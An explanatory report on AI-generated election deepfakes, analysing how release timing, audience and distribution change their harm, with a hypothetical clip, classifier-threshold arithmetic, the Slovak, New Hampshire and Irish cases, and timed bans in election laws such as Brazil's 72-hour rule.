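# AI-generated content that is harmless at one time and harmful at another: rules and classifiers that take timing, audience and distribution into account

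## Why the date can change what a clip does

Some AI-generated content is harmless at one time and harmful at another. The same fake video of a politician may amuse people in spring and mislead them just before an autumn election. Elections are the main case, partly because voters cannot change their votes after a fixed date and candidates are obvious subjects for deepfakes. Deepfakes are realistic images, sound or video, made or altered with AI, that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Anyone who writes the rules for an AI generator, builds the software that enforces them or runs a social platform has to decide how much weight to give the date and other facts outside the content.

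### One clip in four settings

In a hypothetical case, a satirist uses an AI video tool to make a realistic 20-second clip of a candidate, Ana Reyes, announcing that she will close every public hospital. Only the clip's last line and the name of the account that posts it show that it is a joke.

Three months before the vote, the clip is on the satirist's own page, where most viewers follow the account and know what it posts. A stranger may still believe it, but Reyes, the newspapers and the satirist all have time to say the clip is satire, and the stranger has time to hear this before voting.

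On the night before the vote, the clip is passing from phone to phone with no caption, and somebody has trimmed the last line. The people who receive it know nothing about its source except that a cousin or a colleague sent it. Reyes's campaign may not have heard of it, and any denial would have to reach the same phones before morning. Once the recipients have voted or stayed at home, they can't undo it. First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder*, a guide for journalists, describes how the first people to see satire often understand it, but with each re-sharing more people lose the link to whoever made it, especially once it circulates as a screenshot or a meme. A forwarded file lacks the surroundings that help people recognize satire, such as a newspaper's cartoon page.

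In a private group of six friends, the same clip is a joke again. They know the sender and may have been making fun of Reyes's health policy all week. The date hardly matters as long as the clip stays in the group, but it may spread. Cardiff University's *Think before you push the share button* uses the term "context collapse" for when a joke that is clear to an inner circle travels beyond it. The exchange is also hard for an outsider to judge. One person interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study of how moderation works in practice, said that friendly banter and real harm are sometimes hard to tell apart.

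On the day after the polls close, the clip can no longer change any votes, but it could still lead people to dispute the count, protest or refuse to accept the winner. If Reyes won, hospital staff may mistake the clip for her programme. If she lost narrowly and the clip circulated the night before the vote, her supporters have grounds to say that she lost because of a fake, and it will be hard to show them that she didn't. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, expected this sort of damage to be more common than a changed result. They wrote that well-timed fakes would in many cases "at least cast a shadow of illegitimacy" over the election.

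How the date changes a fake's effect depends on what the fake is about. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* separates falsehoods about candidates from falsehoods about the voting process. A clip about Reyes and the hospitals loses most of its effect when voting ends, but one that showed officials shredding ballots might be at its most dangerous the next morning.

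### Timing, audience and distribution

Three things varied across those settings, and it is easy to put down to the date what really belongs to one of the others.

Timing matters because people may see a clip and do something they cannot reverse before a correction reaches them. Chesney and Citron use the term "decisional chokepoints" for narrow windows in which people make irrevocable decisions. A false story that circulates during one may do damage that nobody can repair. The attacker wants to release the fake early enough for it to spread but too late for the victim to debunk it.

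A fake clip affects votes most when people have time to see it before voting but not to see a correction. Suppose the clip needs *h* hours to reach most of the voters it will ever reach, and a correction needs a further *c* hours to reach the same voters. If the clip appears more than *h* + *c* hours before the polls close, the correction arrives in time. If it appears much less than *h* hours before they close, few voters see it while they can still vote. The worst period is in between. With made-up values of 6 hours for *h* and 24 for *c*, it runs from 30 hours to 6 hours before the close. The deadline is earlier for people who vote by post while the campaign is still going on. If a correction never reaches the people who saw the fake, *c* is infinite, and even releasing the clip early doesn't make it safe.

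Some countries ban campaigning by law just before and during a vote. This silence period usually applies to everyone and usually lasts one to three days. ACE Project, an encyclopaedia of election practice, explains the period as time for voters to reflect.

Audience means who sees the clip and what they already know. Distribution means the route by which it reaches them and what it loses on the way. If the full clip is on the satirist's page the night before the vote, regular followers laugh, as they would in any other week. If the trimmed copy circulates three months earlier, it deceives people, perhaps a great many, but Reyes has time to respond. The harm is greatest when people who don't know the source receive the trimmed copy too late for a reply. A rule based only on the date would treat the satirist's followers and the cousin's contacts alike.

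Dating a clip is also complicated, because it has at least three dates: the day someone made it, the day someone posted it and the day someone watched it. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, pointed to this difficulty in a passage reproduced in the Carter Center's collection of election standards. It described the internet as an "asynchronous medium", in which videos from the whole campaign stay available on the day before the vote without any party doing anything. The satirist who posted a clip in the summer has done nothing new in the final week, but people may be watching it for the first time.

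A similar problem arises with satire exemptions, clauses that free satire or parody from a rule, sometimes only if it carries a label. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* finds them in many American state laws on political deepfakes. The satirist's post seems likely to qualify for such an exemption, but it is unclear whether the trimmed copy would too.

### The chain from request to forwarding

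Several actors handle the clip between the satirist's idea and the cousin's phone. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the American standards agency NIST, describes a pipeline from creation to publication to consumption, with different actors at each stage. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* gives separate advice to tool builders, creators and distributors. A finer division is useful for the Reyes clip because some actors have the power to stop it and others have the knowledge needed to judge it.

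| Link | Who controls it | What they can know at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user | The purpose, though not what others will later do with the clip |
| Generation | The company that runs the AI tool | The wording of the request, the account's history, today's date |
| Posting | Whoever uploads the file | The caption, the moment and the intended audience |
| Recommendation | The platform | The account, the caption, who is watching and how fast the clip is spreading |
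| Forwarding | Each recipient, within limits that the messaging service sets | The sender; the service may know only how often people have passed the message on |

The company that runs the tool can make a generation-time check, deciding whether to allow the clip when the user requests it, before anyone knows where or when it will appear. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that such checks will inevitably allow some harmful content and block some harmless content. Their example is a phishing email, which reads like any other email because the harmful part is the web page or attachment it leads to. The model that writes the email never receives that part, so it would have to refuse to write emails altogether to refuse every possible phishing email. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-made child sexual abuse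 imagery. The exception clearly does not cover the Reyes clip, because a satirist and a saboteur could type the same request.

One reply is that the company can know the date, even if it can't know the user's intention. It can look up when Reyes's election takes place and apply a stricter check as the day approaches. This helps against someone who has the idea the evening before the election, but not against someone who made a clip in June and kept it on a laptop. A person who runs a downloaded model at home faces no company check at all. Narayanan and Kapoor see one advantage for companies that host their own models, which is that they can review everything an account has asked for. They think this is far easier than building safety into the model itself.

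When someone posts a clip, the words around it can change its meaning. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI image of a busy street, with no violence and no identifiable person, which becomes a threat when someone posts it with the caption "I know your address". A moderator who looked only at the image would find nothing to object to. The paper also notes that a file can easily lose its provenance data, the attached or hidden information that records how, when and with what tool someone made it. Users can strip out attached data, and platforms may drop it by accident when they re-encode uploads. The Reyes clip may therefore reach the cousin with no record of when it was made.

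Recommendation can change a clip's audience without anybody forwarding it. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) attributes 36.6% of the views in American users' Facebook Feeds between April and June 2026 to recommended posts from sources those users had no connection to. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* adds that such recommendations may include political posts. Strangers can therefore see the clip even if it is posted only on the satirist's page. They would see the account name but would not have learned to expect jokes from it.

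Limits on forwarding are cruder because they apply whatever a message contains. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end and cannot read them, so it limits the trimmed Reyes clip in the same way as a birthday video. The company described its limits in 2024 in *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*, published by Mozilla. A user can forward a message to at most five chats at once, or to only one at a time if the message has already been through at least five forwards. WhatsApp reported that heavily forwarded messages fell by more than 70% after it introduced the tighter limit, and acknowledged that the limit also slows many harmless messages.

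### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

No large platform can have a person watch every clip, so classifiers do much of the sorting. A classifier is a program that assigns content to a category, here "deceptive" or "not deceptive". It typically starts by giving the content a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be deceptive. The operator sets a decision threshold, the score above which the system blocks the clip, labels it or sends it to a person. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, illustrates this with a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

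The system can stop a harmless clip, which is a wrongful block (false positive), or let a deceptive clip through, which is a missed deception (false negative). Raising the threshold generally reduces wrongful blocks but increases missed deceptions.

Suppose a classifier that receives only picture and sound scores the Reyes clip at 0.7, and trimming the last line barely changes the score. A threshold of 0.6 blocks the copy forwarded on the eve of the vote, but also the satirist's post and the friends' joke. A threshold of 0.8 allows all three. No threshold gets all of them right, because what separates them is not in the file. The operator can either feed context signals (facts outside the content, such as the date, place, poster, caption, audience or speed of spread) into the score, or keep the score as it is and move the threshold as the vote approaches.

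Whether to move the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips of candidates, 100 of them deceptive. At a high threshold it blocks 60 deceptive clips and 99 harmless ones; at a low threshold it blocks 90 and 990. Lowering the threshold therefore stops 30 more deceptive clips but wrongly blocks 891 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed deception does more than about 30 times the harm of a wrongful block. Someone might judge it 10 times as harmful three months out, when Reyes has time to answer, and keep the threshold high, but judge it 50 times as harmful on the last night and lower the threshold. These figures are invented, and the break-even ratio rises as deception gets rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 clips were deceptive and the error rates stayed the same, it would be about 300. A wrongly applied label usually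 harms the poster less than a wrongful block, so an operator can reasonably label clips at a lower score than it requires for blocking.

Missed deceptions and wrongful blocks both do more harm as the vote approaches. If a platform removes a satirist's clip on the last evening before the vote, the satirist cannot win an appeal before the polls close, and a joke about a candidate's health policy is worth much less the day after. If both harms rose tenfold in the final days, their ratio would stay the same and the date would be no reason to move the threshold. A stricter rule near the vote is justified only if the harm from missed deceptions grows by a larger factor than the harm from wrongful blocks.

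## Estimating how much more harm a late clip does

A rough estimate of the votes a clip moves can show how quickly the harm from a missed deception grows as the vote approaches. It multiplies six numbers:

votes moved = people reached × share who believe the clip × share of believers whose vote it would change × share who have not yet voted × share whom no correction reaches before they vote × share of the effect that survives until they vote

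Suppose 500,000 people see the Reyes clip, 20% believe it, and it would change the votes of 2% of those believers. That puts 2,000 votes at risk. The number that actually change depends on how many people have yet to vote, how many of them a correction misses, and how much of the clip's effect lasts until polling day. Ninety days before the vote, nobody has voted and a correction will reach 60% of believers in time. If the effect halves every 30 days, an eighth of it is left by polling day, so the clip changes 2,000 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.125 = 100 votes. One day before the vote, 70% have yet to vote, a correction reaches 10% of them, and about 98% of the effect remains. The clip then changes 2,000 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 1,230 votes, about 12 times as many.

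All these inputs are hypothetical. The half-life, the time the effect takes to lose half its strength, matters far more than the others.

| Assumed half-life | Votes moved, 90 days before | Votes moved, 1 day before | Late clip compared with early clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay at all | 800 | 1,260 | 1.6 times |
| 30 days | 100 | 1,230 | 12 times |
| 7 days | 0.1 | 1,140 | about 10,600 times |

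The figure for the late clip hardly changes from row to row, so the half-life mostly determines how harmless the early clip is. Reach, belief and the share of changeable votes don't affect the comparison if they are the same on both dates, but they determine whether either clip matters. If 1,230 people switch from Reyes to her only rival, the gap between the two candidates moves by 2,460 votes. If those people stay at home instead, it moves by 1,230. Either shift would reverse only a very close result.

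### How long the effect lasts

Research on advertising gives the best measurements of decay. In January 2006 the re-election campaign of Rick Perry, governor of Texas, let researchers randomize the start date and amount of its television advertising in 18 media markets. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, tracked voters' opinions with about 1,000 short telephone interviews a day. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, puts Perry's average gain at 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the advertisements ran. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points, which is practically nothing.

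Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, matched interviews with roughly 12,000 Americans during the 2000 presidential campaign to records of the advertisements in their areas. They estimated that the advertisements' effect on opinion had a half-life of about four days, though estimates from different statistical models ranged from two to 11. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was only one or two days. They also used county results from 2000 to measure the effect on votes, and found that each viewing of an advertisement on the day before the election had about 28 times the impact of a viewing in the previous six weeks.

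On these figures, even the seven-day row in the table seems to overstate the early clip's effect. But a constant half-life poorly describes what Hill and colleagues found in the presidential race, where the effect fell steeply for a few days and then levelled off. Between 5% and 10% of an advertisement's impact remained after six weeks. The curve (1 + *t*)^−0.62, where *t* is the number of days, has roughly this shape. It halves in two days and leaves about 10% after 42. Applied to the Reyes clip, it gives about 50 votes for the early release and 820 for the late one, a ratio of 17. A constant two-day half-life over all 90 days would give almost no votes for the early release.

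The effect of a false story about a candidate may also last longer than that of an advertisement. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion articles shifted readers' views on policy by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shift lasted at least a month. But people may hold views on policy less firmly than a preference between candidates.

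Repetition also affects how long a clip's influence lasts. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a panel of 2,588 people who received either one or three messages about climate change. After a week, 32% of the effect remained for one message and 83% for three. By eight weeks the difference had gone. The early figure for the Reyes clip therefore applies to people who saw it only once. A campaign with an advertising budget can keep showing a clip, and every showing renews the effect. In March 2026, Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* described an AI-generated advertisement from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm. It showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico speaking to camera in a video he had never filmed. The midterm election was more than seven months away, but an advertisement that starts in March can still be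 running in November.

### How many votes there are to change

The 2% in the estimate may be too high. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on letters, calls, visits and advertisements with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in American general elections was zero. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months persuaded about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic estimate. The Reyes figures imply one viewer in 250 (20% of 2%), which is about three times the one-in-800 rate but below the most optimistic one. At one in 800, the late clip would move fewer than 400 votes.

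Their findings on timing are harder to reconcile with a stricter rule near the vote. Contact more than two months before an election seemed to persuade people when researchers measured the effect immediately, by about two points on average, with a margin of error that just included zero. That effect faded before polling day, and the same methods used close to the vote usually had no effect even at first. The Reyes estimate assumes that 2% of believers are persuadable on both dates. If that share fell by more than a factor of 12 by the last day, the early clip would move more votes than the late one, even with a 30-day half-life.

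A fake may be an exception to this pattern. Kalla and Broockman argue that late persuasion fails because voters have already heard whatever they care to remember and otherwise vote by party loyalty. A fabricated announcement would be new to them. Kalla and Broockman did find late effects in rare cases, such as when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked hard to find the voters who would mind. A deepfake can attribute such a position, like closing every public hospital, to any candidate. Party loyalty also doesn't guide voters in a primary or a referendum. Campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures by about three points on average, so a late fake may do more damage in those contests than in a general election.

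Experiments with deepfakes provide more evidence about belief than about votes. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger presented an invented scandal about the American senator Elizabeth Warren in several forms and found that the video was about as credible as the same falsehood in text or audio. The study had 5,724 respondents in the autumn of 2020, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

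Another experiment found a larger difference in memory. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that 6% of people later "remembered" the invented event after reading text, compared with 14% after a homemade deepfake and 25% after a better one from a paid service. But the effect on political attitudes was modest, and one of the two stories had no effect, so a false memory of what Reyes said might not change anyone's vote.

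The highest estimate of belief is more recent and comes from a Utah Valley University release carried by TechBuzz News (2026). According to the release, a viewer has a roughly 84% chance of believing a realistic deepfake, and deepfakes changed opinions as effectively as authentic media. If 84% of viewers believed the Reyes clip, the early and late totals would both roughly quadruple, and the late clip would still do 12 times as much damage as the early one. People in an experiment watch what the researchers give them, without a friend's comment underneath or a reason to scroll past.

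Evidence on how long a deepfake's effect lasts covers much shorter periods. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on an experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American version altered a speech by Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed to sympathize with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. The politicians' reputations suffered even among viewers who realized the videos were fake. The experiment lasted a week, so it is informative about a clip released in the last days of a campaign, but the half-life of a clip released in the summer is still a guess.

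### Suspicion and correction

Voters may be more suspicious of damaging news when it comes late. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) presents a mathematical model of someone choosing when to release information before a fixed deadline. Early release allows more time for scrutiny, and willingness to face scrutiny makes the source more credible, so honest sources tend to release information earlier than dishonest ones. Gratton and colleagues found support for this in the timing of American presidential scandals. Holden (2020) concluded in *Vital Signs*, a column for general readers, that voters might rationally assume a scandal is more likely to be fake the closer it breaks to election day.

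If voters reason like this, fewer than 20% will believe the late Reyes clip. But the late clip would still do more harm than the early one unless belief fell to about 1.6%. The model also assumes that people think about why they are hearing something now, and someone who gets a video from a cousin at eleven at night may not. Suspicion also does harm, because people doubt true stories as well. In a further task, Barari and colleagues found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

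The estimate assumes that a correction wipes out the clip's effect, which overstates how well corrections work. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people true and false headlines and tested them again a week later. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag before each headline, some alongside it and some immediately after it. MIT News reports that tags after the headline reduced mistakes by 25.3%, against 8.6% for tags alongside and 5.7% for tags beforehand. This is encouraging for anyone debunking a clip that is already circulating, though a newspaper's correction comes hours later and often reaches different people.

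Suppose each correction removes only a quarter of the clip's effect on the person who receives it. The early clip then moves about 210 votes and the late one about 1,330, so the ratio drops from 12 to about six. Weak corrections make both clips more harmful, but the early clip's harm grows by a larger proportion because corrections had been removing more of its effect. Thorson found something similar in three experiments on what she calls "belief echoes". Negative information about a politician kept affecting people's attitudes after they had accepted that it was false, even when the correction was immediate.

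Speed is the remaining difficulty. During the Irish presidential election of October 2025, researchers could flag posts to the platforms for priority review. According to FuJo's *EDMO Ireland report examines if tech companies acted* (2026), platforms acted on 13 of the 85 items flagged as electoral disinformation. They generally dealt with reported items within 24 hours, but many stayed up for days. A 24-hour delay makes little difference in July, but on the day before a vote it can leave a clip up until polling begins. Removing a clip also doesn't correct it for people who have already watched it, since they may never learn why it disappeared.

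### Three fakes released days before a vote

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake audio recording began to circulate. It appeared to capture Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, talking to the journalist Monika Tódová about how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately called it fake, but the pre-election silence period had just begun, which made it harder for politicians and the media to respond. Progressive Slovakia came second, about five points behind Robert Fico's Smer party, and some commentators attributed its defeat to the recording.

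It is unknown whether the recording changed many votes. Five points is far more than campaign contact normally achieves in the American experiments, although voters in a country with many parties have more parties to switch to. The recording also implicated a politician in fraud in the upcoming election, so it could have damaged trust in the result whoever won.

The New Hampshire case was about turnout. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats to stay at home and save their votes for November. The message was false, because people who vote in the primary can also vote in November. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony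 charges, and a jury later acquitted him of the criminal charges. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, so the call didn't decide the primary, but we can't tell from the result how many people stayed at home because of it.

The Irish case is the best documented. On Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before the presidential election, an account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a video styled as a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. A copy of a real newsreader announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed it, and a copy of RTÉ's political correspondent said that Friday's election was cancelled and that her rival, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that the video had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200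 shares on Facebook in the almost 12 hours before Meta removed it.

ISD and Hope and Courage Collective's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025) found 43 election posts with AI-generated media, most of it of low quality, and singled out this video as highly convincing. YouTube's copy was labelled as AI-generated, but Facebook's was not. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the commission, which oversees Irish elections, used its reporting channels with the platforms to seek the video's removal. Its chief executive, Art O'Leary, was pleased with the response. RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reports that he told a parliamentary committee that "we caught it within minutes of it appearing online". Even if the video was found within minutes, it was on Facebook for 12 hours, and viewers' exposure depended on how long it stayed up.

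The video almost certainly did not affect who won. Connolly led Humphreys 38% to 20% in a poll the week before and won in a landslide. Even if every view came from a different voter, those voters would account for less than 2% of the ballots cast. International IDEA puts turnout at 45.8%, slightly higher than in the previous presidential election in 2018.

A smaller effect is much harder to rule out. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) asked 387 people why they had not voted. The most common answer was being away from home, and none of the top five concerned a cancelled election. But respondents chose their reasons from a list, and a random group of 387 people would include only about three who had seen the video.

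People also had time to respond to the video. Meta removed it on Wednesday, two days before the vote, and newspapers had already reported that it was fake. If the account had posted it at ten o'clock on Thursday night and Meta had taken just as long to remove it, the video would still have been on Facebook at nine on Friday morning, two hours after the polls opened.

### Why falsehoods about the vote gain most from lateness

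R Street Institute distinguishes falsehoods about candidates from falsehoods about the voting process, and the estimate differs greatly between the two. Suppose two other clips of Reyes also reach 500,000 people each. The first is an obvious AI cartoon that mocks her by showing her singing off-key to hospital patients. It can work without anyone believing it, so there is no false belief to correct. Suppose it would put off one viewer in 1,000. The second is a realistic announcement that she has withdrawn. Suppose 20% of viewers believe it, and a quarter of those would have voted for her and now won't.

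The withdrawal clip does almost no harm if it is released 90 days before the election, because Reyes goes on giving speeches and appearing on television. We assume that 99.9% of the people who believe it learn the truth before they vote, compared with only 10% if it is released on the last day.

| Clip | Votes moved, 90 days before | Votes moved, 1 day before | Late clip compared with early clip |
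|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious mockery | 60 | 340 | 5 times |
| Fake hospital announcement | 100 | 1,230 | 12 times |
| Fake withdrawal | 3 | 15,400 | about 4,900 times |

These numbers again use a 30-day half-life and hypothetical inputs, but the order does not depend on the exact values. Mockery does more harm when it comes late only because people have less time to forget it. A fake withdrawal does more harm late for that reason and because ordinary events have no time to disprove it. It also changes far more of its believers' votes, because it removes their reason to vote for Reyes. False news that polling has moved to another day works in much the same way. An election authority can repeat the right date every day, as An Coimisiún Toghcháin did in the final week with digital displays that counted down to polling day, but someone who gets the wrong date on the last evening may not see another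 reminder.

Some falsehoods about voting can survive a long campaign because nothing happens to contradict them. In An Coimisiún Toghcháin's survey, 35% of respondents wrongly thought they had to bring their polling card, and 21% believed their vote would count only if they used the pencil at the polling station. A fake that made people think they lacked the right documents could do damage weeks before the vote. Releasing a fake late adds the most harm when events in the campaign would otherwise soon disprove its claim.

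Earlier dates can be sensitive too. ISD and Hope and Courage Collective counted posts that threatened the integrity of the Irish election and found two peaks, with 19 posts on polling day and 12 on the day nominations closed. The counts are small, but false claims about who is allowed to stand naturally attract attention when nominations close.

### The sceptical case

Many researchers think concern about election deepfakes is exaggerated. Kapoor and Narayanan argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which examined known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* quotes their three main findings: half of the uses were not deceptive, the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI, and demand for misinformation explains more than supply, so it is a better place to look for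 remedies. Schneier agrees and adds that people share political material as a social signal. Somebody who forwards a clip to show which side they are on may not care much whether it is real, and the friends who receive it probably weren't going to vote for Reyes anyway.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, also argue that mass persuasion is difficult and that people won't necessarily consume more false content because more of it exists. Events in 2024 gave the sceptics some support. PolitiFact noted that the Biden call stood out partly because nobody repeated it, and that AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

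Later studies support this. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes reached small audiences, and that the accounts on X that posted the most of them tended to have few followers. If the late Reyes clip had 30,000 viewers, roughly the Irish figure, instead of 500,000, it would move about 75 votes. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), deception is rarer than people feared partly because it carries legal and reputational risks, so influencers, political consultants and other creators usually make their use of AI obvious or use it to promote somebody.

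Much of this is persuasive about deepfakes in general but less so about those released in the last days before a vote. A review of a whole year describes the typical deepfake, which is a poor guide to a convincing one that appears too late for a reply. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* itself locates the danger in "targeted fabrications that appear credible enough to be taken as authentic evidence". Fear for one's reputation restrains a consultant with clients to keep, but does little to restrain whoever runs an anonymous account that is only useful until the vote. Demand doesn't explain everything either. Connolly's supporters did not want to hear that she had withdrawn, but a voter who believed the news would still have acted on it, however reluctantly.

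The finding that people can produce deceptive content cheaply without AI is harder to answer. A voice actor could have recorded the New Hampshire call. If a company's AI tool refuses to make a clip, a determined saboteur can hire an impersonator, edit old footage or use a downloaded model, so a stricter rule at the generator prevents less harm than the estimated 1,230 votes. How much less depends on how many people would give up after a refusal, and an impersonator is harder to find than an AI tool at 11 p.m. the night before an election.

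The sceptics' evidence also affects how broad a timed rule should be. If half of political AI content is not deceptive, banning all of it for 90 days would block a great deal of harmless material to protect very few votes. A rule that covered only realistic clips about withdrawals, polling dates and cancelled elections, and only in the last week, would restrict satirists much less and would apply when the estimated harm is greatest. The fake hospital announcement is a harder case. On the assumptions above, its effect could grow by a factor of six, 12 or 17 as the vote approaches, but it could shrink if voters are as hard to persuade in the final weeks as Kalla and Broockman found.

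## Setting the dates from election law

Election law offers two models for date-based rules. One is the silence period, which applies to true and false campaigning alike. The other is the pre-election window, which lasts weeks or months but covers only deceptive synthetic media. Because the two have different purposes, dates that suit one may not suit the other.

Under international standards collected by the Carter Center, parties should stop active campaigning one or two days before polling day so that voters can reflect without pressure. A truthful campaign poster can put as much pressure on a voter as a fake video. Because a silence period covers both, officials don't have to decide what is true when they have the least time to do it. The standards also call for a reasonable length and consistent enforcement, and consistent enforcement is easier for one day than for 90.

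A pre-election window is meant to stop deception. Legislators accept a longer period because the rule doesn't restrict ordinary campaigning, but someone has to decide whether each disputed clip is synthetic, realistic and misleading.

| Law | Length | Starts | Ends | Whom and what it covers | Does a label cure the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, section 126 | 48 hours | 48 hours before polls close | Close of polls | Everyone; public meetings and election material on television and similar media | No |
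| France, article L49 | Up to 44 hours | Midnight at the start of the day before the vote | Close of polls | Everyone; election propaganda, including online | No |
| Singapore, Cooling-off Day | About two days | Start of the day before the vote | Close of polls | Everyone, with exceptions; campaigning | No |
| Singapore, 2024 deepfake law | 18 days in 2025 | Issue of the election writ | Close of polls | Everyone; realistic fakes of candidates in online election advertising | No exemption for labels |
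| South Korea, article 82-8 | 90 days | 90 days before the vote | Election day | Everyone; realistic AI content used to campaign | No |
| Brazil, article 9-B, paragraph 3-A | 96 hours | 72 hours before voting ends | 24 hours after voting ends | Disputed; new synthetic content with candidates or public figures | No |
| Texas | 30 days | 30 days before the vote | Election day | Anyone who makes and publishes a deepfake video to harm a candidate or sway the result | No exemption for labels |
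| Michigan | 90 days | 90 days before the vote | Election day | Anyone who distributes deceptive AI media to harm a candidate or sway voters | Yes |
| California, AB 2839 | 120 days | 120 days before the vote | Election day, or 60 days later for fakes about election officials and equipment | Anyone who knowingly distributes deceptive election media | For satire, and for candidates' fakes of themselves |

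The entries outside Brazil give the laws as they stood in 2025. Legislatures amend them often, so anyone who puts these dates into a live system should read the current text first. A federal judge has already struck down California's law.

France and Singapore use both models. Besides its weekend of silence, France has a 2018 law that covers the three months before the month of a general election. During that time, a judge can order a website or platform to stop false claims from spreading if they threaten the vote and somebody is spreading them deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The judge has 48 hours to decide, which is too long for a clip that appears the night before the vote.

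Labels matter less as the vote approaches. South Korea requires them on realistic AI campaign material before the 90-day window opens, but bans such material within the window even if it is labelled. A practical reason is that a label can disappear when somebody crops or re-records a clip, and in the last hours nobody has time to put it back.

The estimate for the Reyes hospital clip can be used to compare the American windows. With a 30-day half-life and corrections still reaching 60% of believers, the clip would move about 50 votes if released 120 days before the election, 400 at 30 days and 1,230 on the last day. Texas's 30-day window therefore covers the most harmful period. Extending it to 120 days would add three months when each clip does less damage, but satirists and campaigns would still have to follow the rule and courts would still have to enforce it.

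### Brazil's ban in the last 72 hours

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes detailed election rules and judges cases under them. By law, it must issue the rules by 5 March of an election year. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reported that the judges unanimously approved the new AI rules on 2 March. The first round of voting was on 4 October, so campaigns and platforms had seven months to prepare.

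TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added paragraph 3-A to article 9-B of the court's rules on election propaganda. The paragraph bans publishing, republishing or paying to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. The ban runs from 72 hours before the end of the vote to 24 hours after it, and applies even to content that carries the required label. Platforms must immediately remove anything that breaks the ban, on their own initiative or on a court's order. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the changes, said the purpose was to keep "unwanted surprises" out of the most critical period of the election.

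This rule combines the two models. It is nearly as short as a silence period and, like a window, doesn't restrict other campaigning, but it applies even to content that isn't deceptive. If a satirist used AI to make the obvious cartoon of Reyes singing off-key and first posted it on the Friday before a Brazilian election, that would appear to break the rule, while a pen drawing of the same scene would not.

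A case in Argentina probably explains the breadth of the ban. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, presume that the judges wanted to prevent a repeat of the 2025 Buenos Aires city election. Hours before that vote, an AI-generated video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn, and asking people to vote for her rival, Manuel Adorni. Fake withdrawals benefit more from being released late than almost any other falsehood, so three days of protection are well suited to guarding against them.

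The ban's starting time is not entirely clear. The resolution refers to the 72 hours before and the 24 hours after the "término do pleito", the end of the vote. Brazilian polls close at 17:00 Brasília time on a Sunday, so on this reading the ban began at 17:00 on Thursday 1 October. *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação* (Yuge, 2026) instead counts back from the opening of the polls at 08:00, which would move the start to 08:00 on Thursday. A cautious platform could use the earlier time, but would then remove nine hours of posts that may have been lawful.

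### What "new" means, and who has to obey

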